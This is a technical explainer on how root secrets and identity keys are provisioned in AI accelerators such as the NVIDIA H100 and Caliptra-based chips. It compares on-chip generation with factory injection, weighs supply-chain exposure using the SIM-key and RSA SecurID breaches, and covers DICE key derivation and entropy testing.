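# Keys Generated Inside AI Accelerators: Provisioning, Custody and What Must Still Be Trusted

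## The keys in an AI accelerator and the parties who handle them

An AI accelerator, such as NVIDIA's H100 graphics processing unit (GPU), is a processor for training and running large neural networks. Recent accelerators carry their own cryptographic keys for situations like the following. A developer has trained a model at great expense and wants to run it on accelerators rented in another company's data centre. The developer sends the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model, in encrypted form, and must eventually send the decryption key too. Only people who work for the data centre can inspect the chip. The developer receives a digitally signed message over the network, stating that the device at the other end is a genuine accelerator with approved firmware (the manufacturer's low-level software).

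The developer can trust that signature only if the signing key is secret. Anyone with a copy of the key could produce the same message on an ordinary computer, receive the decryption key and keep the weights. The key might have been copied during a break-in at the data centre, or at the factory months before the developer rented anything. So for each key in the chip, the developer needs to ask whether each company that handled the chip could know the key, or could misuse it without knowing it.

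### Keys, certificates and the machines that guard them

A symmetric key is a secret number used both to encrypt and to decrypt, so sender and receiver must each hold it. According to NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the AES-GCM cipher encrypts traffic into and out of the chip with 256-bit keys. The cipher also attaches a tag to every message so that the receiver can detect tampering.

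A key pair consists of two numbers, a private key that the holder signs with and a public key that anyone can use to check the signature. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. Two machines that share no earlier secret can also use key pairs to agree on a fresh symmetric key over an open line. In practice, a signature covers a hash of the message, which is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the message changes.

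A public key alone does not show whose it is, so a certificate authority (CA) signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a given device. A checker who does not know that CA needs another certificate in which a higher authority vouches for it, and so on up to a root certificate that the checker already holds. Together, these certificates form a certificate chain. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the H100's largely undocumented security design and counted five certificates in the chip's chain.

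Everything then depends on the CA's private key, which normally sits in a hardware security module (HSM), a hardened machine that stores keys and signs with them on request but does not release them. *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2025), an Internet-Draft (a working document, not a standard), describes the usual compromise. The root CA's key stays offline, where a signature may take days or longer, while a subordinate CA stays online and can sign at any time. To get a certificate for every chip on the line, a factory needs the online CA, which is also the more exposed of the two.

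### What the chip contributes

Fuses are storage that factory equipment can write once and nobody can rewrite. They hold secrets and permanent settings, such as whether the debug port is open. The root of trust is the small part of the chip that holds the secrets and measures the first code to run. Its own first instructions are in read-only memory, and no lower layer checks them, so a user has to trust the designer or read the design. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware consortium, publishes the design of one root-of-trust block, Caliptra, with contributions from AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA. According to the version 2.0 specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025), the block takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre of silicon.

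When the chip starts, each piece of software loads the next. Under measured boot, each piece records a hash of the next one before handing over control. *SoK* (Schneider, Masti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of protected-execution hardware, describes this hash as a fingerprint of the software's initial state. Secure boot separately verifies the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and stops the chip from booting if the check fails. Most systems do both, but only measured boot leaves a record that an outsider can examine.

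A chip can also make its keys depend on the measurement. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out how a chip combines its root secret, the random value unique to that chip, with a hash of the first measured code. The chip can then derive keys from the resulting secret. Altered code produces a different secret and therefore different keys, so malicious firmware at this stage cannot simply obtain the keys of the firmware it replaced.

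In attestation, a remote party sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and its own measurements. The remote party then checks the signature and the certificate chain, and compares the measurements with reference values from the manufacturer. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's report has room for 64 measurements. A report that passes these checks establishes which firmware is running, but not whether that firmware has a flaw.

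The software that feeds an accelerator runs on a CPU that the data centre controls. The H100's confidential mode requires a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts under a key unique to that VM and isolates from the operator's software. The operator could tap the connection between the confidential VM and the GPU, so both ends encrypt the data they send over it. The weights are in plaintext inside the GPU's own memory because the chip has to compute with them. Their protection there consists of access controls and the physical difficulty of opening the package.

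### The keys and what a thief could do with them

| Key | Who creates it | Where it lives | How long it lasts | What its theft allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root secret | The chip, or factory equipment that writes it in | Fuses, or a circuit that regenerates it at each start | The life of the chip | Deriving the chip's other long-lived keys and impersonating it from any computer |
| Device identity key | Usually the chip, from the root secret; on the H100, the factory fuses it in | The root of trust | The life of the chip | Certifying attestation keys of the thief's own making |
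| Attestation key | The chip, from a fused secret and firmware measurements | The root of trust | Until the measured firmware changes | Signing false reports in the chip's name |
| Session keys | The confidential VM and the accelerator, jointly | Both ends of the connection | One session | Reading or altering that session's traffic |
| Model key | The model owner | The owner's key store or key broker, then the confidential VM | As long as any copy of the weights remains encrypted under it | Decrypting every such copy |

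In Caliptra, the root secret starts as a 512-bit random number, which the fuses hold in scrambled form. The hardware unscrambles it only at a cold start, derives the device identity key from it and clears it at once. OpenTitan, another open root of trust, also derives its identity key from a root key, according to *Identities and Root Keys*. In July 2023, NVIDIA described a different arrangement for the H100, in which the fuses hold the identity key instead of a root secret. Nertney writes that the factory burns the private identity key into the fuses, keeps the public key, and destroys all copies of the private key during manufacturing. This implies that copies existed outside the chip for a while, and a customer has only NVIDIA's word that none survived.

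The H100 regenerates its attestation key at each full reset, but the calculation is deterministic, so unchanged firmware should produce the same key. A thief who had extracted the key could then still use it after a restart. Because the firmware is closed, Gu and colleagues had to infer from driver code and NVIDIA's patents that a processor called SEC2 generates the attestation key and that only SEC2 can access the identity key.

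Session keys protect the model weights as they travel to the GPU. An H100 and its confidential VM negotiate one master secret and derive 44 keys from it: six for the GPU's control processor, six for SEC2, and 32 for the eight copy engines that move bulk data. Each copy engine has separate keys for the two directions and for user and kernel software. A reset or the shutdown of the virtual machine wipes the keys. But an operator who had recorded the encrypted traffic would need only the key or keys used for the weights to decrypt them, even long after the session had ended.

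A thief who steals any chip key is probably after the model key. Someone with a stolen root secret still has to build a false identity, pass attestation, and wait for the model owner's system to release the model key, which takes time and leaves requests in a log. Someone who steals the model key itself can decrypt the weights with only a copy of the encrypted file, and doesn't need a chip. Revoking a certificate can stop later impersonation, but nothing can take back weights that someone has already decrypted.

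### Public keys that must not change

Fuses also hold data that doesn't need to be secret. To check firmware signatures, the chip needs the manufacturer's public key or a hash of it. Publishing that key is harmless, but it must be protected from replacement, because a chip with an attacker's public key in its fuses would accept the attacker's firmware as genuine. CHIPS Alliance therefore asks for both confidentiality and integrity for the root secret in its table of assets, but only integrity for the firmware verification keys. The root secret and the key hashes can be stored in the same fuse bank. The reference map in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, for example, has one 64-byte field for the root secret and sixteen 48-byte fields for hashes of manufacturer public keys.

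The obvious danger is theft of the matching private key, which the manufacturer uses to sign firmware. A manufacturer that loses this key cannot issue updates and may have to recall every device. Richardson argues that some attackers may find it more practical to replace the public key in the device, add another beside it or damage it than to steal the private key. Caliptra offers some protection against replacement because it includes the hash of the manufacturer's public key in its measurements, so a remote party who compares that hash with the expected value would notice the change.

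### The parties, from design to use

The chip designer designs the logic, writes the boot code and decides where secrets will be stored. The same company usually signs the firmware and runs the certificate authority. The designer also knows any secret that is part of the circuit. Caliptra has one such value, a token that unlocks a blank chip for its first tests. It is a constant in the netlist, the list of gates and wires that defines the circuit, so every chip of that design shares it.

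The foundry makes wafers from the design. It normally handles chips before they have any secrets of their own, but the files it works from contain the shared constants. It could also, in principle, alter the circuit.

The chip next goes to a packaging and test house, often a contractor, which holds the most sensitive position of all the parties. In the sequence that CHIPS Alliance recommends, a test machine runs the first checks and writes the tokens that control later debug access. It then moves the chip into a manufacturing state, starts the programming of the root secret, writes the hashes of the firmware verification keys, and collects the chip's certificate request. The last step permanently locks the chip into its production state. Even a test house that never sees a secret carries the chip's request, which contains the new public key, to the CA. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that with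 Caliptra 1.0 alone, someone on that path could substitute their own request. In the newer sequence, the chip adds an HMAC, a tag that only a holder of the right symmetric key can compute, and the CA's HSM checks the tag before it signs. The Caliptra specification doesn't cover foundry integration or this stage of testing and initialisation, so a chip can fully comply with it even if nobody has examined the factory that made the chip.

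The provisioning CA signs the chip's public key to certify that the chip is genuine. It doesn't need the chip's root secret or private keys to do this. However, it could also sign a key held on a laptop, which would then pass for an accelerator's key. A manufacturer may run several provisioning CAs. For the security chips in its switch trays, NVIDIA lists separate ones for each manufacturing facility.

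The server maker mounts the accelerator on a board with other suppliers' parts. One of these is usually a baseboard management controller, a small computer for remote maintenance. According to Richardson, it tends to have complete access to the main CPU's memory and disks. On some H100 boards, a separate microcontroller from Microchip checks the GPU's firmware before it starts. Neither the server maker nor these suppliers need any of the keys in the table.

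The data-centre operator has the longest and closest access to the accelerator. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100's threat model assumes that the operator controls the host software and can record or alter traffic to the GPU, load other firmware, and move the card from one virtual machine to another. It excludes denial of service and attackers who open the package to probe the silicon. Schneider and colleagues found no design in their 2022 survey that defended against such invasive attacks.

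The last party is the model owner, who creates the model key and sets the conditions for its release. A key broker checks the attestation against those conditions and sends the key if they are met. For this check, the broker relies on the manufacturer for reference measurements and notice of revoked certificates.

One company may fill several of these roles. CHIPS Alliance names Google and Microsoft as committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and both also run data centres. A customer who rents such a chip gets a certificate from the same company that the confidential VM is supposed to keep out. The cryptography works as before, but the customer no longer has assurance from a company independent of the data centre operator.

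How much each party can learn depends heavily on how the first secret gets into the chip. The chip can produce the secret itself (on-chip generation), or an outside machine can produce it and write it in (injection). Caliptra lets the secret come from either the chip's own random number generator or an external source such as an HSM. Richardson calls making an identity key on the chip "avocado" and making it outside the chip "broccoli". In a third method, "carrot", the chip and the device manufacturer each compute the key pair from a seed the chip supplier installed. The seed may come from fuses or from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that regenerates a chip-specific value from small variations in manufacturing.

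## Deciding where the root secret comes from

A designer has to choose among these methods early because the choice determines which circuits the chip needs and which parts of the factory must be secure. Richardson works through each method for the device identity key and its certificate. He does not rank them because, he argues, too many of the relevant factors are human. The same choice applies to the root secret, and an identity key that the chip derives from that secret is only as private as the secret.

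### The chip makes its own key

In the avocado method, the device draws random numbers inside a protected part of the processor, turns them into a key pair and stores the private key permanently, sometimes in fuses. It then sends a certificate signing request. Factory equipment carries the request to the certificate authority (CA), either through the probes that test the circuit board or over a special network connection, and the manufacturer matches it to a serial number. The CA signs a certificate binding the public key to that number. One copy of the certificate goes into the manufacturer's asset database and another to the device. Finally, the device sets a flag or blows a fuse, after which it can neither generate a new key nor accept another certificate from the factory network.

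If the design is sound, no person or machine outside the chip ever holds the private key, but the factory still has to protect the certificate request from being swapped on its way to the CA.

The final flag also matters because an attacker could return a device to its unconfigured state and install a certificate from another CA, a case Richardson considers. The new certificate would not pass for the manufacturer's, so the attacker gains little unless the aim is to steal the device. A thief who replaces the device's identity can also replace the authority that approves transfers of ownership. Richardson gives cars, yachts and aeroplanes as examples of things worth this effort, and a data-centre accelerator is probably valuable enough too.

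Production managers dislike the method because the CA cannot start work until the key exists, so a board may have to wait in the tester until the certificate arrives. The ordinary delay need not be large. If the reply takes two seconds and ten stations share 100,000 chips, each station loses about five and a half hours over the lot. A broken connection to the CA is worse because it stops all ten stations. A certificate is not secret and does not have to be inside the chip, so a manufacturer could reduce this risk by collecting the requests on the line and publishing the certificates later.

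The method also relies on the chip's own random number generator, which outsiders may be unable to check. A weak generator can produce keys that look normal but that an attacker can guess.

### The factory writes the key in

In the broccoli method, a machine in a restricted area of the factory generates the key pair, prepares the signing request and sends it to the CA. The CA can return the certificate before the device is ready for it. Programming equipment then writes the private key, the certificate, the trusted public keys and the first firmware into the device in a single step.

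Generating keys outside the chip lets engineers test one generator thoroughly and replace it if it fails, whereas on-chip generation depends on a small circuit in every chip. The CA can also sign a week's certificates in advance, so the production line keeps running if the connection drops. The manufacturer knows that each public key is authentic because its own equipment produced it. With on-chip generation, it has to establish that each request came from the chip in the tester.

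The drawback is that the private key exists outside the device. The machine that generated it could keep a copy, as could the factory's key store, the programming equipment and anyone who administers them. Copies remain until somebody deletes them, and they remain longer when the factory prepares more certificates in advance. Richardson observes that the method makes the manufacturing infrastructure a more valuable target.

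A factory can shorten the time a key is exposed by generating it at the moment of installation and never storing it. But the production line then has to wait for the CA again, which gives up much of the advantage of injection. Moving the key into the device is also awkward, because the standard protocols for delivering a key from a server strongly recommend encrypting it in transit, and a new device has no key yet to decrypt it with. Richardson thinks a private wired network inside the factory may be acceptable instead of encryption.

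### Both sides compute the key from a seed

In the carrot method, the silicon supplier gives each chip a unique seed, typically of at least 256 bits, and sends the device manufacturer a list of the seeds over a secure channel. When the chip first starts, it feeds its seed into a pseudorandom number generator, which always produces the same output from the same seed, and makes a key pair from the output. The manufacturer runs the same algorithm on its own computer to generate the same key pair, has its CA certify the public key, and destroys its copy of the private key. The Trusted Computing Group describes this procedure for its Trusted Platform Module, a security chip common in PCs.

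Here the silicon supplier knows the seed and can therefore compute the private key. The device manufacturer also holds the seed and key for a time, but can destroy them once it has the certificate. Richardson considers the transfer of seeds between the two companies the least secure step. The seeds usually travel in batches, often by courier. Deriving the seed from a PUF does not prevent this exposure, because the method requires the supplier to disclose the value.

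This arrangement makes production easier. The manufacturer can calculate keys and certificates in batches, before or after it builds the devices, offline and in another country. The chip does not need a random number generator to make the key. The device factory handles no private keys, so it can operate at a lower level of security, but the silicon supplier charges more for operating at a higher one. An accelerator company that designs its own silicon would fill both roles, and would mainly gain the ability to certify in batches.

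A board maker can also buy a separate security chip that comes with a key and certificate installed. Richardson points out that someone who steals a box of these chips in transit could use them to sign as the board maker's devices. Suppliers often require an activation password for this reason, but the password is probably stored unencrypted in the board's firmware.

### What happened to two stores of secrets

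When keys are generated on the chip, there is no list of private keys for an intruder to copy, or for an administrator to hand over in response to a criminal's bribe or a government's order. Two incidents suggest how much this protection matters.

The first concerns SIM cards, each of which contains a symmetric key called Ki. The mobile operator needs the same key to recognise the phone, so the card maker writes the keys into the cards and sends the operator a file listing them. The Intercept (2015), using documents from the whistleblower Edward Snowden, reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had set out to collect these keys in bulk. Their targets included Gemalto, the largest SIM maker, which produced about two billion cards a year.

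According to the documents, GCHQ searched the email of people at card makers and mobile operators for technical terms connected with key transfers. In one two-week trial in early 2010, it read the mail of 130 people and obtained nearly 8,000 keys. In another, it obtained 85,000 from six email addresses. According to one GCHQ document, many card makers sent the files by email or file transfer with encryption the agency could break, or occasionally with no encryption.

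One GCHQ slide also claimed access to Gemalto's entire network. Gemalto (2015) disputed this six days after the story appeared. It concluded that the two agencies had probably carried out an operation, but that the intruders had reached only its office networks, where it stored no SIM keys. It added that only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges in one GCHQ table came from SIM suppliers, and that it had never sold cards to the Somali operator from which GCHQ reportedly took 300,000 keys. Android Central's *Gemalto denies 'massive theft' of SIM card encryption keys* later reported that several security researchers accused the company of badly underplaying the attack.

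Theft from Gemalto's own key store is unproven, but Gemalto accepted that the agencies had targeted keys on their way between companies, which didn't require breaking into a factory. The SIM system has to send these files because the operator needs each SIM's secret key (Ki). An accelerator with a key pair doesn't need to share its private key, because a remote party can check its signatures with the public key alone. A manufacturer that injects the private key therefore chooses to take the same kind of risk, in return for easier production or better random numbers.

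The second incident concerns SecurID, a token made by the company RSA that displays a changing code for logging in to a network. The token computes the code from a secret seed, and the server that checks the code needs the same seed. In March 2011 RSA announced that attackers had extracted information about the product. It said it was confident that the information did not permit a successful direct attack on its customers.

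In June RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, confirmed in a letter to customers that someone had used the information in an attempted attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, which said it had thwarted the attempt. Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* (2011) printed the letter. In October, Coviello (2011) told the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives in *Written Testimony* that RSA still knew of only one such attack.

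Neither the letter nor the testimony identifies what the attackers took. Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens* said the replacement programme and the attacks on defence contractors seemed to confirm many experts' suspicion that the attackers took the seeds. The security company Sophos listed several possibilities, including the seeds and the records linking them to serial numbers and customers. Those records matter because a thief with a seed still has to find out whose token it belongs to. A factory that injects identity keys similarly has to track which key belongs to which chip, at least until it has programmed the keys into the chips.

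Remediation was expensive even though the only known follow-on attack had failed. RSA's parent company, EMC, spent $66.3 million on it between April and June 2011 and had $81.3 million in reserve for it at the end of June, according to Computerworld's *EMC expects RSA breach cost US$81.3 million* (2011). Finextra described the replacement offer as covering virtually all of the 40 million tokens in use. Dark Reading's *RSA SecurID Breach Cost $66 Million* describes a narrower offer, with new tokens for the third of RSA's customers who used them to protect intellectual property and corporate networks, and extra monitoring for the others. Replacing an accelerator's root secret would be harder than mailing back a token, because nobody can rewrite a secret in the chip's fuses and the equivalent remedy would be a new chip.

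### A lot of 100,000 chips

To compare the methods, suppose that a company makes 100,000 accelerators and that any factory writing secrets into them uses ten programming stations. One machine generates the secrets and, where the factory prepares them in advance, another stores them. With the shared seed, the silicon supplier sends ten batches of 10,000 on separate drives, and both companies erase each batch before starting the next. Nobody keeps backups.

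| Method | Places outside the chips where a secret could exist | Chips exposed if a thief copies the fullest place once | Chips exposed if a thief watches the busiest place throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip generation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Injection, all keys prepared in advance | 12: generator, store, ten stations | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Injection, each key made when needed | 11: generator, ten stations | Up to 10 | 100,000 |
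| Shared seed | 24: supplier's generator, store and ten stations; ten drives; manufacturer's store and computer | 10,000 | 100,000 |

With on-chip generation, a thief has to extract each chip's secret from that chip separately. The zeros are correct only if the secret cannot leave the chip during testing, and somebody has to check that the design ensures this.

Generating each injected key only when it is needed protects well against someone copying the files once, but hardly at all against malware that stays on the generator for the whole run. The figure of 10,000 for the shared seed assumes that the supplier erases old batches. If it forgets to, the figure becomes 100,000. Each backup also adds to the number of places where secrets are stored.

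The number of places does not measure the likelihood of theft. Twelve well-guarded machines may be safer than one employee's mailbox. The shared seed has the most places partly because it moves secrets into a factory that should be better protected. The table also leaves out two dangers. If all 100,000 chips contain the same badly designed random number generator, an attacker might be able to guess many of their secrets without stealing anything. And whichever method the company uses, a thief with the CA's signing key could certify any number of false chips.

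Injecting the root secret at the factory is reasonable when the company has good reason to distrust the chip's generator and can keep its key machines isolated, with few secrets stored on them. For an accelerator that will hold valuable model weights, on-chip generation has the stronger case, because the company can test a generator design before production but cannot prove years later that nobody copied a key file. A designer might also combine the two by hashing a random number from outside with one from the chip. Outsiders could not predict the result if either source were good, and the factory could not work it out unless the chip's generator were weak.

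### Reading a vendor's statement

A customer usually has to judge all this from the vendor's documentation. NVIDIA says the private signing key in its Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, is "fused at the time of manufacturing" and is never exposed to software, firmware or the host system. Both statements could be true whether the chip drew a random number and blew its own fuses with it, or a tester blew the fuses with a number from a server. The second statement covers the finished chip in use, but not the equipment that programmed it.

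Other common assurances have similar gaps. Even if each chip has a unique key, the factory could still have a list of them all. A chip may derive its identity key internally from a root secret that came from outside. A vendor that has deleted its copies once had them, as NVIDIA's 2023 account of the H100 implies. For an assurance to be useful, the vendor has to name the circuit that produced the random bits and say whether any outside equipment could read the result before the chip was locked. A customer could also ask what the factory does when a chip's generator fails its self-test, since injecting a secret would be an easy way to make that chip usable.

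In the following table, "unstated" means that the vendor's description leaves the point open. "Not checked" is not a finding about the vendor.

| Vendor and chip | What the vendor or its researchers state | Where the secret originates | Copies outside the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | The factory burns the private identity key into fuses, then destroys all copies | Outside the chip, by implication | Yes, by implication, until destroyed |
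| NVIDIA Blackwell | A private signing key, fused at manufacturing, that software, firmware and host never see | Unstated | Unstated |
| Huawei Ascend 910A | A hardware security module on the chip is the root of trust | Not checked | Not checked |
| AMD accelerators | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Intel accelerators | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Google accelerators | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
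| Apple chips before the A9 | A random identifier, fused at manufacturing and unknown to Apple | Unstated | None known to Apple |
| Apple A9 and later | The Secure Enclave generates the identifier and writes it to the fuses | Inside the chip | None, according to Apple |

The Huawei entry comes from *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), which describes a research prototype from Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich. The prototype runs on modified firmware and, unlike the H100's confidential mode, needs no confidential VM on the host. The model owner has to trust only the accelerator, so the origin of the accelerator's root key matters even more. Google's commitment to Caliptra does not settle where its root secret comes from, because Caliptra accepts a secret from either source.

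Apple's Secure Enclave is a useful comparison, although it is a security processor in phone and computer chips, not an AI accelerator. Its root secret is called the unique ID, or UID. MacRumors' *Touch ID and A7 Secure Enclave Detailed in Updated Apple Security Document* (2014) reported that Apple said it did not know the UIDs of its A7 chips. That promise covered only Apple's own knowledge, and it came with no explanation of what would prevent a supplier from having a copy.

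Apple's *The Secure Enclave* now describes how the UID is created. From the A9 chip onwards, the Secure Enclave's random number generator produces the UID during manufacturing, and software running entirely inside the Secure Enclave writes it to the fuses. The UID is never visible outside the device, so Apple and its suppliers have nothing to store. Apple has put the generator's entropy source, the circuit that supplies the raw randomness, through a validation programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the public document for that programme, Apple claims that the source works correctly from −25 to 125 degrees Celsius.

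The statement covers only the UID. The Secure Enclave has another root key, the group ID, which is the same in every device with a given chip model. Chips that each generated their own random key would not get the same value, so the group ID must have come from outside the chip. When a vendor claims that keys are generated on-chip, customers should check which keys the claim covers.

Even a precise vendor statement about where the root secret comes from has to be taken on trust. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists what users of protected-execution chips have to assume, including that the design is secure, that the factory built that design, that neither the manufacturer nor anyone else learned the root secret during production, and that nobody can cheaply extract it afterwards. The paper also distinguishes between a manufacturer that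 builds the chip as designed but might try to read its secret and one that alters the design. On-chip generation can stop the first, but the second could fit a generator whose output it can predict. The documentation would still be correct in saying that the chip generates its own secret.

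## Generating the secret inside the chip

CHIPS Alliance publishes Caliptra's boot code and manufacturing procedure, so outsiders can follow how a chip makes its own root secret and work out who might see it. The version 2.0 specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025) describes two modes. In subsystem mode, Caliptra is the root of trust for the whole chip and can send data directly to the circuit that writes the fuses. In passive mode, it is one block in a chip whose designer supplies the rest of the security logic. Only subsystem mode includes the built-in procedure for making the secret.

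### From random bits to fuses

Moving a chip from its test states into the manufacturing state closes most of the debug access that engineers had during the first tests. The chip records its state in fuses, so it can't go back. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification, the procedure then runs as follows:

1. The test machine sets a bit in a register, through the debug port, to request a new root secret.
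2. At the next reset, Caliptra's boot code, which sits in read-only memory (ROM), finds the request and checks that the chip is in the manufacturing state.
3. The ROM code reads 512 bits from the chip's internal random number generator.
4. It passes them to the fuse controller in sixteen pieces of 32 bits or eight pieces of 64 bits, depending on the fuse design.
5. It tells the controller to compute a digest of that block of fuses, which locks the block against further writing.
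6. It sets a bit to report success or failure. The test machine reads this bit and completes whatever burning steps the fuses need, such as raising the voltage.

The test machine sends a request and gets back a status bit, so it never needs to handle the secret.

The factory has to act on the failure bit, because nobody can reset a blown fuse. If the power fails after the first of sixteen writes, the fuses hold 32 random bits followed by 480 zeros, and the chip has one of only about four billion possible secrets. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a guide to deriving keys from a root secret, includes a factory test that checks that the chip's outputs differ from those of an all-zero secret. That test would detect an unprogrammed chip, but not one with a partly written secret.

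### Who could see the value

The random bits travel unencrypted from Caliptra's processor, across the chip's internal bus, to the fuse controller. The company that designs the surrounding chip must ensure that no other circuit can intercept them. CHIPS Alliance also requires that no changeable firmware anywhere on the chip can read the fuses that hold secrets. If someone later unlocks debugging, Caliptra erases its working copies of the secrets before the debug port opens.

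An auditor should look closely at how the ROM code finds the fuse controller. The code reads the controller's address from a register, which CHIPS Alliance lists among those that a test machine can rewrite through the debug port in debug or manufacturing mode. A dishonest test house might therefore be able to redirect the secret to memory it can read, unless something else in the chip prevents it. Whether anything does depends on how the designer has connected Caliptra to the rest of the chip.

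Someone in the supply chain could also try to extract the secret after the fuses are set, by disturbing the chip's voltage or clock or by measuring its power use. CHIPS Alliance gives the highest priority to attacks that leave the chip working, because the attacker can put the chip back into the supply chain and impersonate it later without anyone noticing.

### The key that a class of chips shares

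The hardware uses an obfuscation key to decrypt the 512-bit random number in the fuses, and the result is the root secret. The factory doesn't have to encrypt anything beforehand, because the chip treats the random number as ciphertext.

The obfuscation key can be a constant in the circuit, identical in every chip of the same class, or it can come from a physical unclonable function (PUF) and differ from chip to chip. CHIPS Alliance prefers the PUF but permits either.

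A shared constant protects against someone who has only the fuse value, perhaps from photographing the fuses under a microscope or tapping the wires that lead from them. It offers little protection against the designer or the foundry, and anyone else can get the constant by taking apart a single chip, whose loss won't alarm anybody. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells designers to treat any secret built into the circuit as having low value, falling to zero within "a number of quarters".

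A leaked constant doesn't reveal any chip's root secret by itself. If each chip generated its own fuse value, a thief still has to read the fuses of every chip he wants to impersonate. The leak does more damage if the factory injected the values, because anyone with the constant and a copy of the factory's file can work out the root secret of every chip in the file.

OpenTitan also scrambles its fuses with constants from the circuit design. According to its *Hardware Interfaces* documentation, the chip maker must replace the default constants before sending the design to the foundry. A chip maker that forgot would probably be relying on values anyone can find in the public source code.

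### Two chips can use Caliptra and get their secrets differently

Caliptra permits a factory to take the 512-bit number from an external HSM. This has all the problems of injection, even though the chip contains the same open design. Chips in passive mode follow the older Caliptra 1 procedure, which takes the number from outside the chip.

CHIPS Alliance requires chips in subsystem mode to use Caliptra's internal random number generator. This rule covers the random numbers Caliptra uses for its own operations, but the specification still lists the external HSM as a permitted source for the fuse value. None of the fields that CHIPS Alliance defines for the chip's certificates records which source the factory used. The provisioning guide doesn't settle which source a factory must use either, because CHIPS Alliance states that nothing in the guide is a condition of using the Caliptra trademark.

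Even when a chip generates its own secret, part of the generator lies outside Caliptra's open design. Conference slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025) place the noise source and the fuses in a wrapper around the Caliptra hardware, so each chip maker must supply its own. A customer told that an accelerator uses Caliptra should ask which mode it runs in, who generated the fuse value and what circuit produced the noise.

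Google describes a way to use both sources. The chip contributes at least 256 bits of internal randomness, the factory injects at least 256 bits more, and the chip combines them at every start:

`UDS = KDF(32, internal_entropy, external_entropy, "UDS")`

UDS is the root secret, and 32 is its length in bytes. KDF is a key derivation function, a one-way calculation that turns secret input into a key. The factory must not keep the number it injects or inject the same number into more than one chip.

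### From the root secret to the identity key

Caliptra follows DICE, the Trusted Computing Group's scheme for deriving a chip's keys from its root secret. In simplified notation, the steps to the device identity key are:

```
U      = Decrypt(K, IV, F)
C      = KDF(U, "idevid_cdi")
s      = KDF(C, "idevid_ecc_key")
(d, Q) = KeyGen(s)
```

- F is the 512-bit number in the fuses.
- K is the obfuscation key.
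- IV is a fixed 16-byte constant in the ROM.
- U is the root secret.
- C is an intermediate secret, which DICE calls a compound device identifier.
- KDF here is built from HMAC, and the words in quotation marks are labels that make each output different.
- s is the starting value for key generation.
- KeyGen produces a key pair on a standard elliptic curve, P-384.
- d is the private identity key and Q is the public one.

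The KDF is one-way, so nobody can recover U from C after the chip has erased U. A second calculation with the label "idevid_mldsa_key" gives a key pair for ML-DSA, a signature scheme that should resist quantum computers. Learning s would not reveal the ML-DSA key.

Unlike the usual DICE calculation, Caliptra's leaves the firmware hash out of C, so the identity key stays the same through every firmware update. Caliptra then mixes in any randomness the owner added, and after that a hash of the first changeable firmware and the chip's debug state. It derives the attestation keys from the resulting secrets.

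None of the four steps adds any randomness. Someone who knows K can therefore try each possible value of F, calculate the public key it would produce and compare it with the chip's real public key. If the generator can produce only four billion values of F, there are only four billion possible identity keys, however long the keys are.

### How a chip produces randomness, and how much

An on-chip generator begins with a noise source, a circuit whose output depends on small physical effects such as heat or variations in timing. A digitiser turns the noise into bits. Health tests check the bits for obvious faults, and a conditioning step compresses them into a shorter string with less bias. OpenTitan's *ENTROPY_SRC HWIP Technical Specification* describes this order, and OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* shows that the conditioning step uses the SHA-3 hash function. In one generation of its Xeon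 processors, Intel uses AES-CBC-MAC for conditioning, followed by a deterministic generator that expands the result into as many bits as software requests.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out how to evaluate such a source in *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (2018), usually known as SP 800-90B. It measures unpredictability as min-entropy:

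`H = −log2(p_max)`

Here p_max is the probability of the most likely output. A fair coin has one bit of min-entropy per toss. A source that produces ones 70 per cent of the time has about 0.51 bits per raw bit.

NIST bases its entropy measure on the most likely output because an attacker will try that one first. A faulty generator might give all zeros half the time and 512 perfectly random bits the other half. Its Shannon entropy is about 257 bits, but an attacker who guesses all zeros will be right for half the chips, so its min-entropy is only one bit.

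Conditioning can concentrate entropy but can't create it. Google's guide requires a root secret of at least 256 bits, conditioned from at least 512 bits of entropy. If the chip's source produces one bit value 70 per cent of the time, the chip would have to collect about 1,000 raw bits to meet this requirement. If it collected too few, the conditioned output would still look random.

The ROM specification also describes a bypass mode that lets engineers study the generator's output without conditioning. If this mode is on when a chip generates its root secret, the fuses could contain raw, biased noise. The setting is in another register that a test machine can rewrite during manufacturing, so the factory should record its value when the chip generates the secret.

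### What the health tests catch

SP 800-90B requires two continuous tests. The repetition count test fails when the source produces the same value too many times in a row. NIST calculates the limit as follows:

`limit = 1 + ceil(−log2(α) / H)`

In this formula, α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm, H is the min-entropy that the designer claims for each sample, and "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. CHIPS Alliance sets Caliptra's default limit at 41 identical bits. The formula also gives 41 for a source with one full bit of entropy per sample and a false-alarm rate of 2^−40, or about one in a trillion.

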